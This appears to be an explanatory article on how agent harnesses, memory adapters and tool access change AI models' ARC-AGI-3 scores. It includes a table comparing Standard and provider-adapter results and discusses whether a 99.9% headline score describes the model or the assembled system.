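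Harnesses that let a model run code are harder to classify. ARC Prize used the Duke harness as evidence against engineered harnesses, but searching a history with Python is useful far beyond these games. The same researchers later developed PRO-LONG, which ARC Prize tested with GPT-6 Astra. In a maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving guards, and one to check its predictions against what happened. The model wrote these programs itself, in a coding environment that the researchers supplied. But ARC Prize points out that the human testers had no such tools, and it treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The scoring adds to the advantage, because a model can test a plan in its own simulation of the game without using up any actions.

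General tools can be enough for very high scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, raised the same model's score to 99.95% with basic tools for running commands, searching text and handling files. NVIDIA reached 100% with its own agent system, AVO. Both results come from organizations that sell or promote agent software. The results also probably come from the public games, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* uses that set to score outside entries for ARC-AGI-3. The gains over 30.16% are therefore approximate.

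More hand-built structure doesn't always help. Tufa Labs won an early prize in the 2026 competition with a small open model that wrote its own code, and ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools harmful. The team's harness also deleted the oldest messages to make room, much like the official harness that OpenAI criticised, so deleting history evidently hurts some systems less than others.

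The model can also supply part of the harness. *VISTA*, the agent system in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), revises its own memory as it plays, and one version can also change its skills and tools. On the public games, this had clear benefits over a version with a fixed harness. Such a system's structure comes from the model's experience with the task, so it is harder to credit to a human designer.

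### Which score describes the model

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Many reports compare this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the older model had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives GPT-6 Astra's score with that harness as 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW, a technology news site that had made the same mistaken comparison in its own coverage, argues that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", while OpenAI sells a model.

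This is a fair complaint about the comparison, but it is less convincing as an account of what a model is. No score on an interactive task comes from a model alone. The 62.7% also came from an assembled system, which deletes the model's reasoning after every move. TNW itself notes that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer, so a customer can buy something close to the system that scored 99.9%.

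ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness tests all models under the same minimal conditions, which ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to handle. The adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed. Its results are somewhat harder to compare because each company's features are different, but the setup is closer to how people use the models.

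The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for newer models with the Standard harness, and for two of them with the adapter as well. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the harness, but that score is too far above the model's Standard score to come from the same set-up.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
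|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by 2 with the adapter. GPT-4 and Llama-3 similarly swapped ranks on I-RAVEN when they had to give values instead of choosing from a list. With the adapter, all three models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly rank them. The Standard scores still separate them, but those scores partly depend on how well each model keeps useful notes when it loses its private reasoning.

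The gap between the two scores may shrink without any change to the harnesses. Between the best runs, the gap was 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harness research will move into the models, as chain of thought did when OpenAI built it into o1.
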